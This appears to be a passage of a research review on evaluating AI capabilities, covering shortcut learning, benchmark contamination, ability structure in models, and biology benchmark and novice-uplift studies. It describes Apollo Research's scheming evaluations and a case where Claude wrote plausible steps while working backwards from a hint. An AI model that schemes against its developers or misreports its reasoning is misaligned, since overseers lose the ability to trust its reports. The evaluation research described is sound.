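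In each puzzle, they disrupted what the network had stored about one square at a time. The square where the player's *following* move would land was unusually important. Disrupting it at one layer lowered the network's log odds for the right immediate move by an average amount that would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Excluding two squares that were bound to matter, the most influential other square had less than a third as much effect. A simple program trained on the network's internal state could also identify the player's best following move with 92% accuracy.

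Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but that this behavior varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adds that learned expectations about good moves can override the look-ahead. So the same network can take different routes in different positions, and an ability it has will not always determine its move.

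A network of this kind can learn the rules of chess in a general form, even though much of its strategy does not carry over to unfamiliar boards. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained one to copy the moves chosen by Stockfish, but removed certain positions from its training data, such as those with three white queens. All its moves were legal on familiar positions, and at least 96% were legal on most kinds of position it had never seen. On boards with up to 15 white knights, 90% of its moves were legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's choice.

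The same team entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third out of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row. But on Lichess, where it played people and other programs, its rating was about the same in both games, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on patterns and memorised openings, while Stockfish searches in the same way wherever the pieces start. This would explain the similar ratings, since the network's human opponents also lost the benefit of recall in Chess960.

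### Changing the question

Most models that matter for safety are too large to trace in such detail, and many are not open to outsiders, so researchers often change the question instead. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives an earlier example of this reasoning, using a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were and not what they looked like.

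A rule based on position and a rule based on shape give the same answers as long as position and shape go together, so more pictures of the same kind would never have revealed which rule the model was using. Geirhos and colleagues point out that only a test that differs systematically from the training data can tell the two apart. They describe a medical system that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had partly learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, using clues such as a metal token in the picture. It did much worse on scans from new hospitals.

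"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes rats that seemed to navigate a maze by the colour of its walls but were actually smelling the paint. Using smell counts as a shortcut only if the experiment was meant to test colour vision.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, applied the idea to language models. They took 11 tasks that models did well and changed a basic rule in each, but kept the method of solving it the same. One task was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" means nine. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, 7 + 2 makes nine, so you write 0 and carry 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so the answer is 100. This is possible for someone who understands carrying but not for someone who has only memorised ordinary sums.

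A model might also fail because it hasn't understood the new rule, so the team gave it a much simpler question under the same rule, such as which number comes next in base 9. The team tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, all now old. The models did better than chance on most of the changed tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the originals. Wu and colleagues infer that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual rules.

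A drop like this is hard to interpret if the changed task is also harder. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo 2, a model whose training text is searchable. It solved 82.0% of school maths problems, but only 25.6% of versions that used longer numbers, decimals or binary. Those versions are rarer in the training text, but most people would find them harder too.

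Because the training text was open, Li and colleagues could also look for the source of particular mistakes. In one case, the model had to count how often a fruit appeared in a list. It went through the list item by item and then gave the wrong total, 5. The phrase "appearing 5" is common in the training text. For the errors they studied, they compared how strongly the model favored each possible next word or digit with how often that option followed the preceding words in the training text. Depending on the task, these local word patterns were the strongest of the influences they measured for up to 67% of the wrong words or digits. This measure is a correlation, so it suggests but doesn't prove that the patterns caused the errors.

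They also found a case where working step by step lowered accuracy. When asked to capitalise well-known book titles, OLMo 2 got 87.5% right if it answered at once and 26.7% if it wrote out its steps. It could apparently recall the titles, and writing out the steps gave it more chances to make mistakes. Testers who required the steps would have badly underestimated its ability.

### Reworded exams and remembered code

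A gentler change is to keep the problem and alter only the wording. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, took 100 questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and had GPT-4o rewrite each in two ways. One version paraphrased the question, and the other described its main subject without naming it. Across six models from 2024 and 2025, average accuracy was 61.5% on the original questions, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions.

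This is weak evidence that the models relied on familiar wording. The average fall on the indirect versions is 7.0 points in the study's breakdown by model but 11.5 in its breakdown by subject. GPT-4o, which wrote the new versions, did no worse on them, and did about nine points better on the paraphrases. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29.2% on the original questions, little better than guessing among four options, so something may have gone wrong in collecting its answers. A rewritten question can also be vaguer than the original, which makes it harder for anyone.

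Another experiment in the study gives stronger evidence. Reddy M and Karmakar hid one of the *wrong* options in each of 513 questions, told each model which option was right, and asked it to supply the missing text. Knowing the subject helps little, because a question can have many wrong answers. On average, the models reproduced the exact text of the hidden option 14.2% of the time. Some wrong options are easy to guess, such as the missing number in a sequence, but the task would be much easier for a model that had seen the questions before.

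Code offers a similar test. In SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bugs in public software projects, a model reads a bug report and has to fix the bug. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only the report, without the code or even a list of files, and asked which file contained the bug. A programmer would normally have to look through the code to find out, but the best model named the right file up to 76% of the time. On projects outside the benchmark, the best result was 53%.

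The difference suggests that the models remembered the benchmark's projects. The 53% figure shows that even in other projects, a model can often locate a bug without inspecting the code. It may infer the file from the wording of the report and the way programmers usually name things, or it may remember those projects too. Repairing the bug takes more than finding the file, so these results don't show that the model can repair it. But a model that finds the file without inspecting the code has skipped a step that testers might have counted as essential.

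### What a change in score can separate

If a model's score falls after a test is changed, familiarity probably helped it with the original, provided that the new version is no harder and the model understood it. A steady score is harder to interpret, because the model may have reasoned its way to the answer, learned the new version in training, or learned a pattern broad enough to cover both versions.

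*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) offers terms for these possibilities. It defines "memorisation" as reproducing a stored text almost word for word, and "comprehension" as answering from learned associations, which can still work when a question is paraphrased. "Reasoning" is a search through intermediate steps in which the model chooses each step based on the last and decides when to stop. Paraphrasing a question can expose memorisation in this narrow sense, but a model that still answers correctly may be relying on associations.

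In their example, a model that has seen only three school maths problems of a certain kind may have to work out how to solve a new one, while a model that has seen 10,000 may solve it out of habit, which they compare to "muscle memory". There is no obvious number of examples at which reasoning turns into recall. The same is true of people, since an experienced accountant does without thinking what a trainee has to puzzle out.

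In a dangerous-capability evaluation, whether a model has learned a general method or only patterns from familiar examples matters mainly when the harmful task is unfamiliar, such as finding a new software flaw. If the task resembles thousands of examples in the training data, those patterns may be enough to complete it, and a low score on base-9 sums or a similar test would be weak evidence about the danger.

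### Problems that nobody had solved

A model cannot recall an answer that did not exist when it was trained, and in 2026 AI systems solved some famous open problems. In October, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof uses a completely new construction. In the same month, Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, which overturned a long-standing assumption about how quickly a computer can solve a basic logic problem. Anthropic says an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input.

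In December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These results show that models do more than repeat what they have read. They also make it unwise to assume that the models of 2026 share GPT-4's failures from 2023.

A proof shows that its conclusion follows, and a proof checker can confirm every step, but neither shows how the model found the idea. The model might have reasoned from first principles, combined techniques from fields that few people know equally well, or tried a very large number of ideas and kept the few that worked. Each of these could produce something new, and very broad recall would help with all of them. The companies have not named the algorithms involved in the cryptographic results and are withholding their methods.

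One way to learn more is to read what a model writes as it works. Nwadike and colleagues recommend that evaluators judge these intermediate steps as well as the final answer, checking whether the steps are valid and whether they reflect the process that produced the answer. They think the steps should often be informative because a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each word or part of a word it produces, which makes it difficult to complete a search of unpredictable length in one go. Writing down intermediate results lets the model keep going for as long as the problem requires.

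Written steps can still mislead, as Claude's description of carrying the 1 did. Anthropic's researchers found a more troubling case when they gave Claude a hard calculation and a hint about the answer. Claude wrote out what looked like a calculation, but the researchers could see inside the model that it was working backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead there. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so even accurate written steps may leave out much of how a model reached its answer.

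## Do a model's skills divide up as a person's do?

Testers can look for patterns in models' scores even when they can't see how the models reach their answers. If models that lack one skill nearly always lack certain others, a few well-chosen tests could indicate what a model can't do, even if it works differently from a person. Tests of people rely on such patterns, which psychologists have studied for over a century, but researchers have only recently begun to check whether models show the same ones.

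### Predicting one human skill from another

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at number puzzles, and scores on two kinds of number puzzle are even more closely related. Psychologists summarise these patterns with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations among many scores. In the simplest version, each score is a weighted sum of the factors plus an error.

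The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory came out of this research. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) describes its three levels. The bottom level consists of narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence. The middle level consists of broad abilities, such as reasoning and working memory. The top level is a single general factor, *g*, which accounts for their tendency to rise and fall together. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. Nearly all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow CHC, openly or not.

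These correlations describe differences between people, so they reveal little about abilities that every healthy adult has. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hiring. Employers look at specialist skills because they can expect any adult candidate to perceive, reason and communicate well enough to work. They can't expect this of an AI system, which may lack a "hidden" capability that the job needs and the employer never thought to test.

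### Crystallized and fluid intelligence

CHC includes an older distinction between crystallized and fluid intelligence. Crystallized intelligence is the knowledge and practised skill a person has built up. Fluid intelligence is a person's ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on what they have already learned. The two correspond roughly to recall and reasoning.

Some observers argue that language models have mostly crystallized intelligence. A model learns so many patterns in training that it can do very well on a university entrance exam without being as good at unfamiliar problems as a person with the same score would probably be. On this view, exam results make a model look better at handling new situations than it is.

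Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that AI progresses fastest where training data and tests are plentiful, and that some human abilities, such as noticing that a plan isn't working, leave few traces in text. They asked three leading models of late 2025 to build a small web app for practising chess endgames. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code, but most often filled the app with impossible chess positions. A novice programmer might struggle with the code, but would at least check that the app did its job. Mineault and colleagues expected that newer models might fix this particular fault.

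There is good evidence against the argument that models only retrieve patterns. They have improved at games and puzzles that barely feature in their training data, and they do better when they have longer to think. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are even harder to explain as retrieval. But this evidence doesn't rule out a more modest version of the argument, that models have some fluid intelligence but need far more examples or more steps than a person to get the same result.

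More importantly for a tester, it seems that the two kinds of intelligence need not go together in models. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. Knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size, while scores for logical and quantitative reasoning were clearly higher in models that had learned to reason at length before answering. A developer can therefore raise one without raising the other much, so a tester can't safely infer a model's reasoning ability from its knowledge, or the reverse.

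### Giving models a human report card

*A Definition of AGI* applies CHC directly to models. Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score models on ten abilities based on CHC's broad abilities, each worth a tenth of the total.

GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned all ten points for mathematics, all ten for reading and writing, seven for on-the-spot reasoning, four for working memory and none for storing new long-term memories. No healthy adult has a profile like that. Both models are now old, so their totals are a poor guide to current systems, but GPT-5's individual scores show how far apart a model's abilities can be.

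Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a model uses a strength to make up for a weakness. A model that cannot store new memories can keep an entire codebase in its context window, the text it can consider at one time. A model that recalls facts unreliably can look them up with a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues think these workarounds create a "brittle illusion of general capability". For example, processing a long context takes a lot of computation, and they expect context windows to be too small for tasks that build up days or weeks of material.

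Researchers who want to know whether a model has each underlying ability try to avoid relying on tests that it could pass through "compensatory strategies". Someone testing for danger wants to include those strategies, because they are other routes to the same attack. A model that can hold everything relevant in its context doesn't need long-term memory for an attack that takes an afternoon, but the lack of it may well stop an attack that takes months.

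Hendrycks and colleagues also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. The comparison works for tasks that need every part, but a particular harmful task may need only some of them. The researchers do not use their score to measure danger. They define "Pandemic AI" and "Cyberwarfare AI" separately, and note that such systems could arrive before or after AGI.

### Which abilities go together in models

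Using human categories for models raises the question of what a word like "reasoning" means when it describes a machine. Freiesleben argues that an ability gets its meaning from a nomological network, which is a web of abilities, test scores and the relations that a theory expects between them. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in 1955. In a network based on CHC, for example, people who reason well should also have good working memories, but needn't have much emotional intelligence.

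Researchers can check these expectations. Scores for related abilities should correlate, which psychologists call convergent validity, and scores for unrelated abilities should not, which they call discriminant validity. The capability graphs in some safety arguments are small networks of such expectations, and their arrows should be checked the same way.

Some studies suggest that a model can reason very well but have a poor working memory. Either one of the tests is faulty or the human network is wrong for models, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Freiesleben would start from the human network, so that words keep their usual meanings, and would often suspect the tests first, because AI benchmarks are still crude. That order is reasonable for a young science, but it is risky in a safety test, because a tester who always blames the test will never discover that a model can reason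 well without a good working memory.

Several teams have looked for the network by fitting statistical models to the benchmark scores of many AI models. Kearns (2025) reviews their work in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac used the scores of 591 AI models on a public leaderboard and assigned its tests to abilities borrowed from CHC, such as fluid reasoning and domain knowledge. They could not get an acceptable fit while keeping these abilities separate. A general factor did fit, and accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. Their final version had only one other factor, which combined reading and writing with domain knowledge. Burnell and colleagues had earlier found three factors among 29 AI models, but the fit fell short of the usual standard.

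So models' skills did not divide up as CHC would predict, but they were still substantially correlated. Kearns's own analysis used 19 subtasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of language and reasoning puzzles. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the average correlation between two subtasks was 0.64. Correlations ranged from 0.11 for the least similar pair to 0.93 for two subtasks that both involve looking up the attributes of listed objects. One factor accounted for 72% of what the scores had in common.

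A model that does badly on some of these tests usually does badly on most of the others. This is the best evidence that substitution has limits, because a model needs a strength somewhere else to make up for a weakness. It also means that a low score is some evidence about skills that nobody measured.

How well a model's score on one subtask predicts its score on another depends on which models are compared. Large models do better than small ones at almost everything, which accounts for part of the correlation between subtasks. When Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.64 means that about 27% of the models in the bottom half on one subtask are in the top half on the other. At 0.48, it is about a third. A developer deciding whether to release a large model has to allow for the possibility that it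 is in that third.

The number of separate abilities is also uncertain, because the number a study finds depends partly on how it scales the scores. When Kearns converted the scores to a scale that spreads out results near 0% and 100%, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for about 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Nearly the same three appeared whether or not the analysis took account of model size.

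### Rating questions as well as models

Zhou and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by rating the questions. Their method, ADeLe (*Nature*, April 2026), does not assume that people and AI systems have the same structure of abilities, and it can profile one model without data from other models.

ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as attention and logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover other features that make a question harder, which are its volume and its atypicality (how unlike familiar material it is). A separate measure covers how hard the answer is to guess.

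The scales run from 0 to 5 and above. As a rule of thumb, each step up from level 1 divides the number of people who could answer by ten, so about one person in ten could answer a level 2 question and one in a thousand a level 4 question. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and its ratings agreed well with those of human raters on a sample. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right. Zhou and colleagues estimate it using only questions that rate no higher on any other scale.

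One example is a small version of DeepSeek-R1, with abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It scored 90.5% on school maths problems that typically demand levels 2 and 1 in those abilities, and 13.3% on olympiad problems that demand levels around 4 and 5. It also did slightly worse on science questions (59.1%) than on some easier olympiad problems (61.8%), although the science questions require less reasoning and more knowledge. These results would be hard to explain if all four sets were treated as tests of "reasoning".

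The team then trained a separate program for each model to predict, from a question's ratings, whether that model would answer it correctly. To judge each program, they took pairs of questions, one the model got right and one it got wrong, and counted how often the program gave the first a higher chance of success. Guessing would score 0.5. The programs averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of training and 0.75 on benchmarks left out entirely.

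These are good results for predicting single answers. But the most accurate of the 15 models was OpenAI's o1, from 2024. The test also used written questions with one checkable answer each, and answering those is very different from working through an attack as an agent. Even on these questions, the programs misranked about a quarter of the pairs from new benchmarks.

Some of the programs' predictive power has little to do with ability. Given only volume, atypicality and how hard the answer is to guess, they still scored 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks. Their predictions relied partly on how people had built the questions and how familiar the material was.

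ADeLe also helps show how far a model's strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. In the paper's supplement, Zhou and colleagues compare a model's ability with the question's demand on each scale, turn each gap into a chance of success, and average the chances. An ordinary average lets strengths offset weaknesses freely, so chances of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.5. A geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product, gives 0.3 because low values reduce it more. The formula that predicted best lies between the two and gives about 0.35.

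They conclude that a model with a large shortfall on one scale will probably fail, even if its other abilities exceed what the question requires. That would limit how far one ability can make up for another, but the formulas differ only slightly in how well they predict. The best scored 0.757, against 0.741 for the ordinary average and 0.738 for the geometric mean.

ADeLe's ability scores also include the effect of workarounds. If a model answers questions that seem to demand difficult logic by recalling similar ones, its logic score rises, except to the extent that the atypicality scale accounts for the recall. The score is therefore less useful for learning how a model works, but it may be a fair guide to which similar questions the model can answer, as long as the workaround still works on them.

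### Checking a precursor against the real thing

Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) directly checks one set of tests for precursor capabilities, the easier skills that developers treat as an early warning. In May 2024, the company built tests of reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what others know, two skills it considered necessary for scheming. In one test, a model had to order supplies for a gender reveal party without revealing the baby's sex to the parent it worked for. In December 2024, Apollo published a fuller set of tests, in which models discovered that their goals conflicted with those of their developers or users.

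Apollo later ran 22 models on both sets, repeating each test 100 times per model at three difficulty levels, which differed in how much help the model received. The precursor scores explained little of the variation in the fuller scores. The easy versions were somewhat useful as predictors, but the hard ones were useless or misleading.

Apollo also looked for pairs of pass marks that would give warning, where no model below the mark on the precursors would exceed the mark on the fuller tests. It found some, but they often held almost trivially, and many of the more useful pairs failed to flag models that exceeded the mark on the fuller tests. Apollo judged the precursors clearly too unreliable for high-stakes decisions.

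The two sets seem to have measured different things. Scores on the precursors correlated at 0.816 with an index of general capability, so they largely reflected how good a model was overall. For the fuller tests, the correlation was 0.412, just below the roughly 0.42 needed for statistical significance by the usual standard with 22 models.

This result does not prove that models can scheme without the precursor skills. Apollo Research thinks the fuller tests partly measured what models tend to do as well as what they can do, and a test of skill might predict a tendency poorly. The hard precursor tests also often depended on a single unexpected insight, which even very capable models missed. Apollo presents the comparison as a small piece of evidence and advises testers to measure the capability itself wherever they can.

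### Are tasks that are hard for people hard for models?

Within one kind of task, what is harder for people is often harder for models too, as evaluators assume when they test only the easiest attacks. When Apollo's staff moved a precursor test from easy to medium by giving the model less help, the model's score fell in 75.9% of cases and rose in only 8.3%. In ADeLe, a question's level reflects how few people could answer it, and models also succeed less often as the level rises.

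The order does not hold across different kinds of task. Few people could match GPT-5 at mathematics, yet it scored zero for storing new memories, which almost everyone can do. This unevenness seems to be similar across developers. Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems and found larger differences between abilities than between model families. This helps testers a little, since a gap in one company's model is a reason to look for the same gap in another's.

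Difficulty can also be measured by how long a task takes a skilled person. This predicts models' performance on software tasks well, as they fail more often on tasks that take people longer. Mineault and colleagues report that GPT-4 could complete half of the tasks that take a person four minutes. Anthropic's Mythos could complete half of those that take 16 hours, which is 240 times as long.

Models' success still falls off with task length differently from people's. If a task is a series of equal steps and a model has the same small chance of failing at each, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time will be about 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds half the time. The ratio is about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 to Mythos and 0.04 for people.

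A model that completes half of all 16-hour tasks would therefore complete 80% of those lasting about three hours. A person who also completes half of all 16-hour tasks would complete 80% of those lasting just under 40 minutes. The person would do better on tasks longer than 16 hours. If success follows a Weibull curve, a standard formula for survival over time, these ratios imply that the model would complete about 3% of 160-hour tasks and the person about 21%. Mineault and colleagues suggest that people hold up better because they learn as they go and notice when something goes wrong.

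A tester who finds that a model equals a professional on two-day tasks, and assumes the same at other lengths, would thus underestimate it on short tasks and overestimate it on very long ones. This matters for hacking tests too, since testers often rate the difficulty of those tasks by how long they take a person. That time also depends on the route the person took. If a person spends most of a week-long task reading manuals, a model that can recall them has much less to do, so the task is easier for it than its length suggests.

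## What do expert-level scores on biology tests show?

Scientists usually learn to answer the questions in biology tests by working in a laboratory for years. Models now answer many of these questions better than scientists do, without any laboratory experience.

### The questions and the experts

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) contains questions about laboratory methods and about why an experiment might have failed. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which leave out explicitly hazardous material. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every true one and no false ones.

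Guessing rarely works under this rule, since a question with six statements has 64 possible answers. The rule also makes small differences in knowledge look large. If every question has six statements, someone who judges each statement correctly 77% of the time, independently of the others, will get about 21% of the questions fully right (0.77 to the sixth power). Someone who judges 91% of the statements correctly will get about 57%.

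*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measures expert performance using scores from specialists who had not seen the questions before. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues. They scored 22.2% on VCT. In 2025, the leading model outscored 94% of the expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities. The 94% is the model's rank among the experts, not the share of questions it answered correctly.

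This baseline measures how well virologists answer an unfamiliar written question alone in half an hour. At work they could ask a colleague, check their own records or run a small experiment, so the comparison probably understates how well they can troubleshoot a failed experiment.

FutureHouse, which aims to automate science, released *LAB-Bench* in 2024. The benchmark covers a wider range of research, with multiple-choice questions that involve finding facts in papers, reading figures and tables, searching databases, correcting protocols and working with DNA sequences. FutureHouse held back a fifth of the questions to help detect whether models had seen the public ones in training. Rodriques (2024), announcing *LAB-Bench*, cautioned that the human scores might understate how well trained molecular biologists would do. If so, a model could beat the human score without matching those biologists.

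### Scores in late 2026

Reflection compared 13 models whose weights anyone can download, including its own model, Beam. The comparison used the 107 questions in the July 2026 version of VCT that need no images, and three related tests. The models answered in a single response without tools, so they could not look anything up.

| Test | Subject | Expert reference | Best of 13 open models |
|---|---|---|---|
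| VCT, text only | Virology methods and troubleshooting | 21.1% | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with human pathogens | 31% | 61.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine molecular biology | 33% | 59.3% |
| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems, answered in writing | 14% | 47.9% |

The expert references for the pathogen and molecular biology tests are slightly above the median score of specialists who answered questions matched to their fields, while the one for World-Class Biology is slightly above the average for biologists with PhDs. The gaps are still large. Even the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3% on the pathogen test, and the leading companies' closed models are generally stronger than open ones.

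When every model scores above the expert reference, that reference no longer separates more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. Reflection assessed Beam's effect on the risk of biological weapons as "Limited", even though Beam came first on the pathogen test, 30 points above the expert reference. The *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that VCT does not measure whether anyone could carry out the work, or how much a model would improve a user's results.

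### What a correct answer requires

A virologist who correctly answers a test question about why an experiment failed has probably seen similar failures. They may remember one that looked the same, or work out from the biology which explanations fit. People usually learn this judgement in the lab, where they also learn to handle equipment and keep samples clean. A person's correct answer is therefore some evidence of practical skill, even though the question does not test it.

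A model can get the same judgement from text. Papers, theses, manuals and online discussions describe many failed experiments, and a model may have read far more of these descriptions than any virologist. It could recall a close match, or combine several partial matches with some reasoning. Either way, its answer is no evidence of practical skill, because the model did not learn the judgement alongside the skill.

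Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that VCT tests more than the ability to look things up. Novices with internet access and up to an hour and a half per question scored only 5.1%. The relevant facts may be online, but answering the questions requires knowing which ones matter and how they fit together. So the models either have some of the expert judgement that testers call tacit knowledge, or were trained on enough text to do without it.

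An expert-level score doesn't show whether a model reasoned its way to the answers or remembered them. A researcher quoted in Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* thinks it is generally impossible to tell which of the two a system did to solve a reasoning problem.

Tests can make recall less useful by asking about unpublished results. Turner describes an OpenAI test called Bio-Probe, which uses 21 private results from experiments that seven academics ran in 2025 or 2026. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the result supports the hypothesis. It cannot have read the answer, but it can still use published work on similar experiments.

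*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) takes a similar approach to testing how well AI agents choose the next experiment. It is unrelated to FutureHouse's similarly named test. It consists of 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories working on drug discovery and genomics. For each decision, an agent sees the records that existed at the time and must choose a next step. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one.

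One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed but had failed to see that it applied. A question that lists statements to judge partly reveals which knowledge applies, because the question writer has already picked out what might matter.

Still, the marking criteria reflect what each laboratory decided. An agent that chose a different but equally good experiment could lose marks, so the low scores may partly measure disagreement with one group of scientists. Each agent also tried only 20 tasks, once each.

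### Novices with and without models

A model's score also doesn't show how well a person would do with the model's help. Zhang and colleagues, mostly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, studied whether novices did better with models than with the internet alone.

The researchers recruited two groups. The first was ten people from outside science and engineering, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film or psychology. They worked through written questions over two months, alternating between using models and working without them. The other 47 people had technical backgrounds and could program in Python, but had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Each typically did one long coding task, either with models or without.

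The first group answered questions from VCT, LAB-Bench, the three other tests in the table above and Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. The second group worked on a set of biology coding tasks and a long virology design problem. The eight task sets had time limits ranging from an hour and a half to 13 hours. Participants with access to models could use several at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, all of which are now old.

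Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy itself rose about 3.5 times, from about 5% to just over 17%. Even an odds ratio of 2.63, the low end of the interval, would be a large effect.

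The novices did better with models on seven of the eight task sets. Their scores rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on VCT and from 10.4% to 41.3% on the pathogen test. The largest gain was on a DNA design task, from 16.7% to 77.8%. By late 2026, three of the open models in Reflection's comparison passed every completed attempt at a similar task without human help, though the test used only ten DNA sequences.

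Experts had taken four of the tests, and novices with models beat them on three. The novices with models scored 27.7% to the experts' 22.2% on VCT and 41.3% to 31.0% on the pathogen test, but only 25.3% to 32.5% on routine molecular biology. The novices could spend an hour and a half on each question in these tests, at least three times as long as the experts, who might have done better with another hour. Extra time does not explain the gain from using models, because the novices without models had just as long and barely improved as they went on.

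### When the model does better alone

On most of the tests, the best model alone beat novices who were using models. On LAB-Bench, models alone scored 60.5% and novices with models scored 42.2%. On the molecular biology test, the scores were 49.2% and 25.3%, so about half of the available accuracy was lost between the model's output and the novice's final answer.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the novices relied on the models too little. Most tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred to the models more tended to do better. A user who simply copied the best model's answers would often have scored higher, so a trial with novices can understate what a model makes possible on written tasks. Copying is a different route from learning the subject with a model's help, and it requires much less of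 the user.

Humanity's Last Exam was an exception. Novices using models scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues think working back and forth with a model may help more on open-ended questions. However, a few participants had found questions from this test posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

On the long virology problem, novices did about equally well without models (58.2%) and with them (53.4%). The researchers had given every participant the main paper on the subject, which they think turned the task from finding the right literature into interpreting it. If they are right, much of the models' help on other problems was in identifying what had been written and which parts mattered, which is mostly recall. But this was a single problem, and the version for human participants left out part of the instructions.

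The study has other weaknesses. The same ten people gave all the novice answers on the six written tests. Some participants had experience evaluating models or writing prompts, so they may have been better than most people at using models. Everyone knew whether they could use a model, which could have affected how hard they tried.

Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because many of the questions were harmless and a person may run into a refusal without mentioning it. The researchers used language models to label participants' comments, and the labels oddly record refusals by a model for 22.1% of participants in the condition without models.

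### From choosing answers to writing a protocol

Besides answering separate questions correctly, a person who wants to carry out a procedure has to choose the steps, put them in order and include everything essential. The UK AI Security Institute studied this kind of task in the trial that CSIS describes and found that a frontier model multiplied non-experts' odds of writing a feasible virology protocol by 4.7.

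The practical meaning of this ratio depends on how many people would succeed without a model. If 5% would, the ratio implies that about 20% would succeed with one, so most would still fail. If half would succeed without a model, it implies that about 82% would succeed with one.

The result matches a threat model more closely than a VCT score does, because the novice has to produce a whole plan. It also makes it less likely that models help only when someone else has already broken the problem into questions. But someone following a feasible written protocol still has to recognise what each step should look like when it works, and know what to do when it doesn't.

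### Reading raw laboratory data

In *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues argue that most biology benchmarks are narrow and test only knowledge, while real research is often ambiguous. Their benchmark consists of 750 tasks written by experts. Models were better at synthesis, communication and structured interpretation than at other kinds of task, according to OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026).

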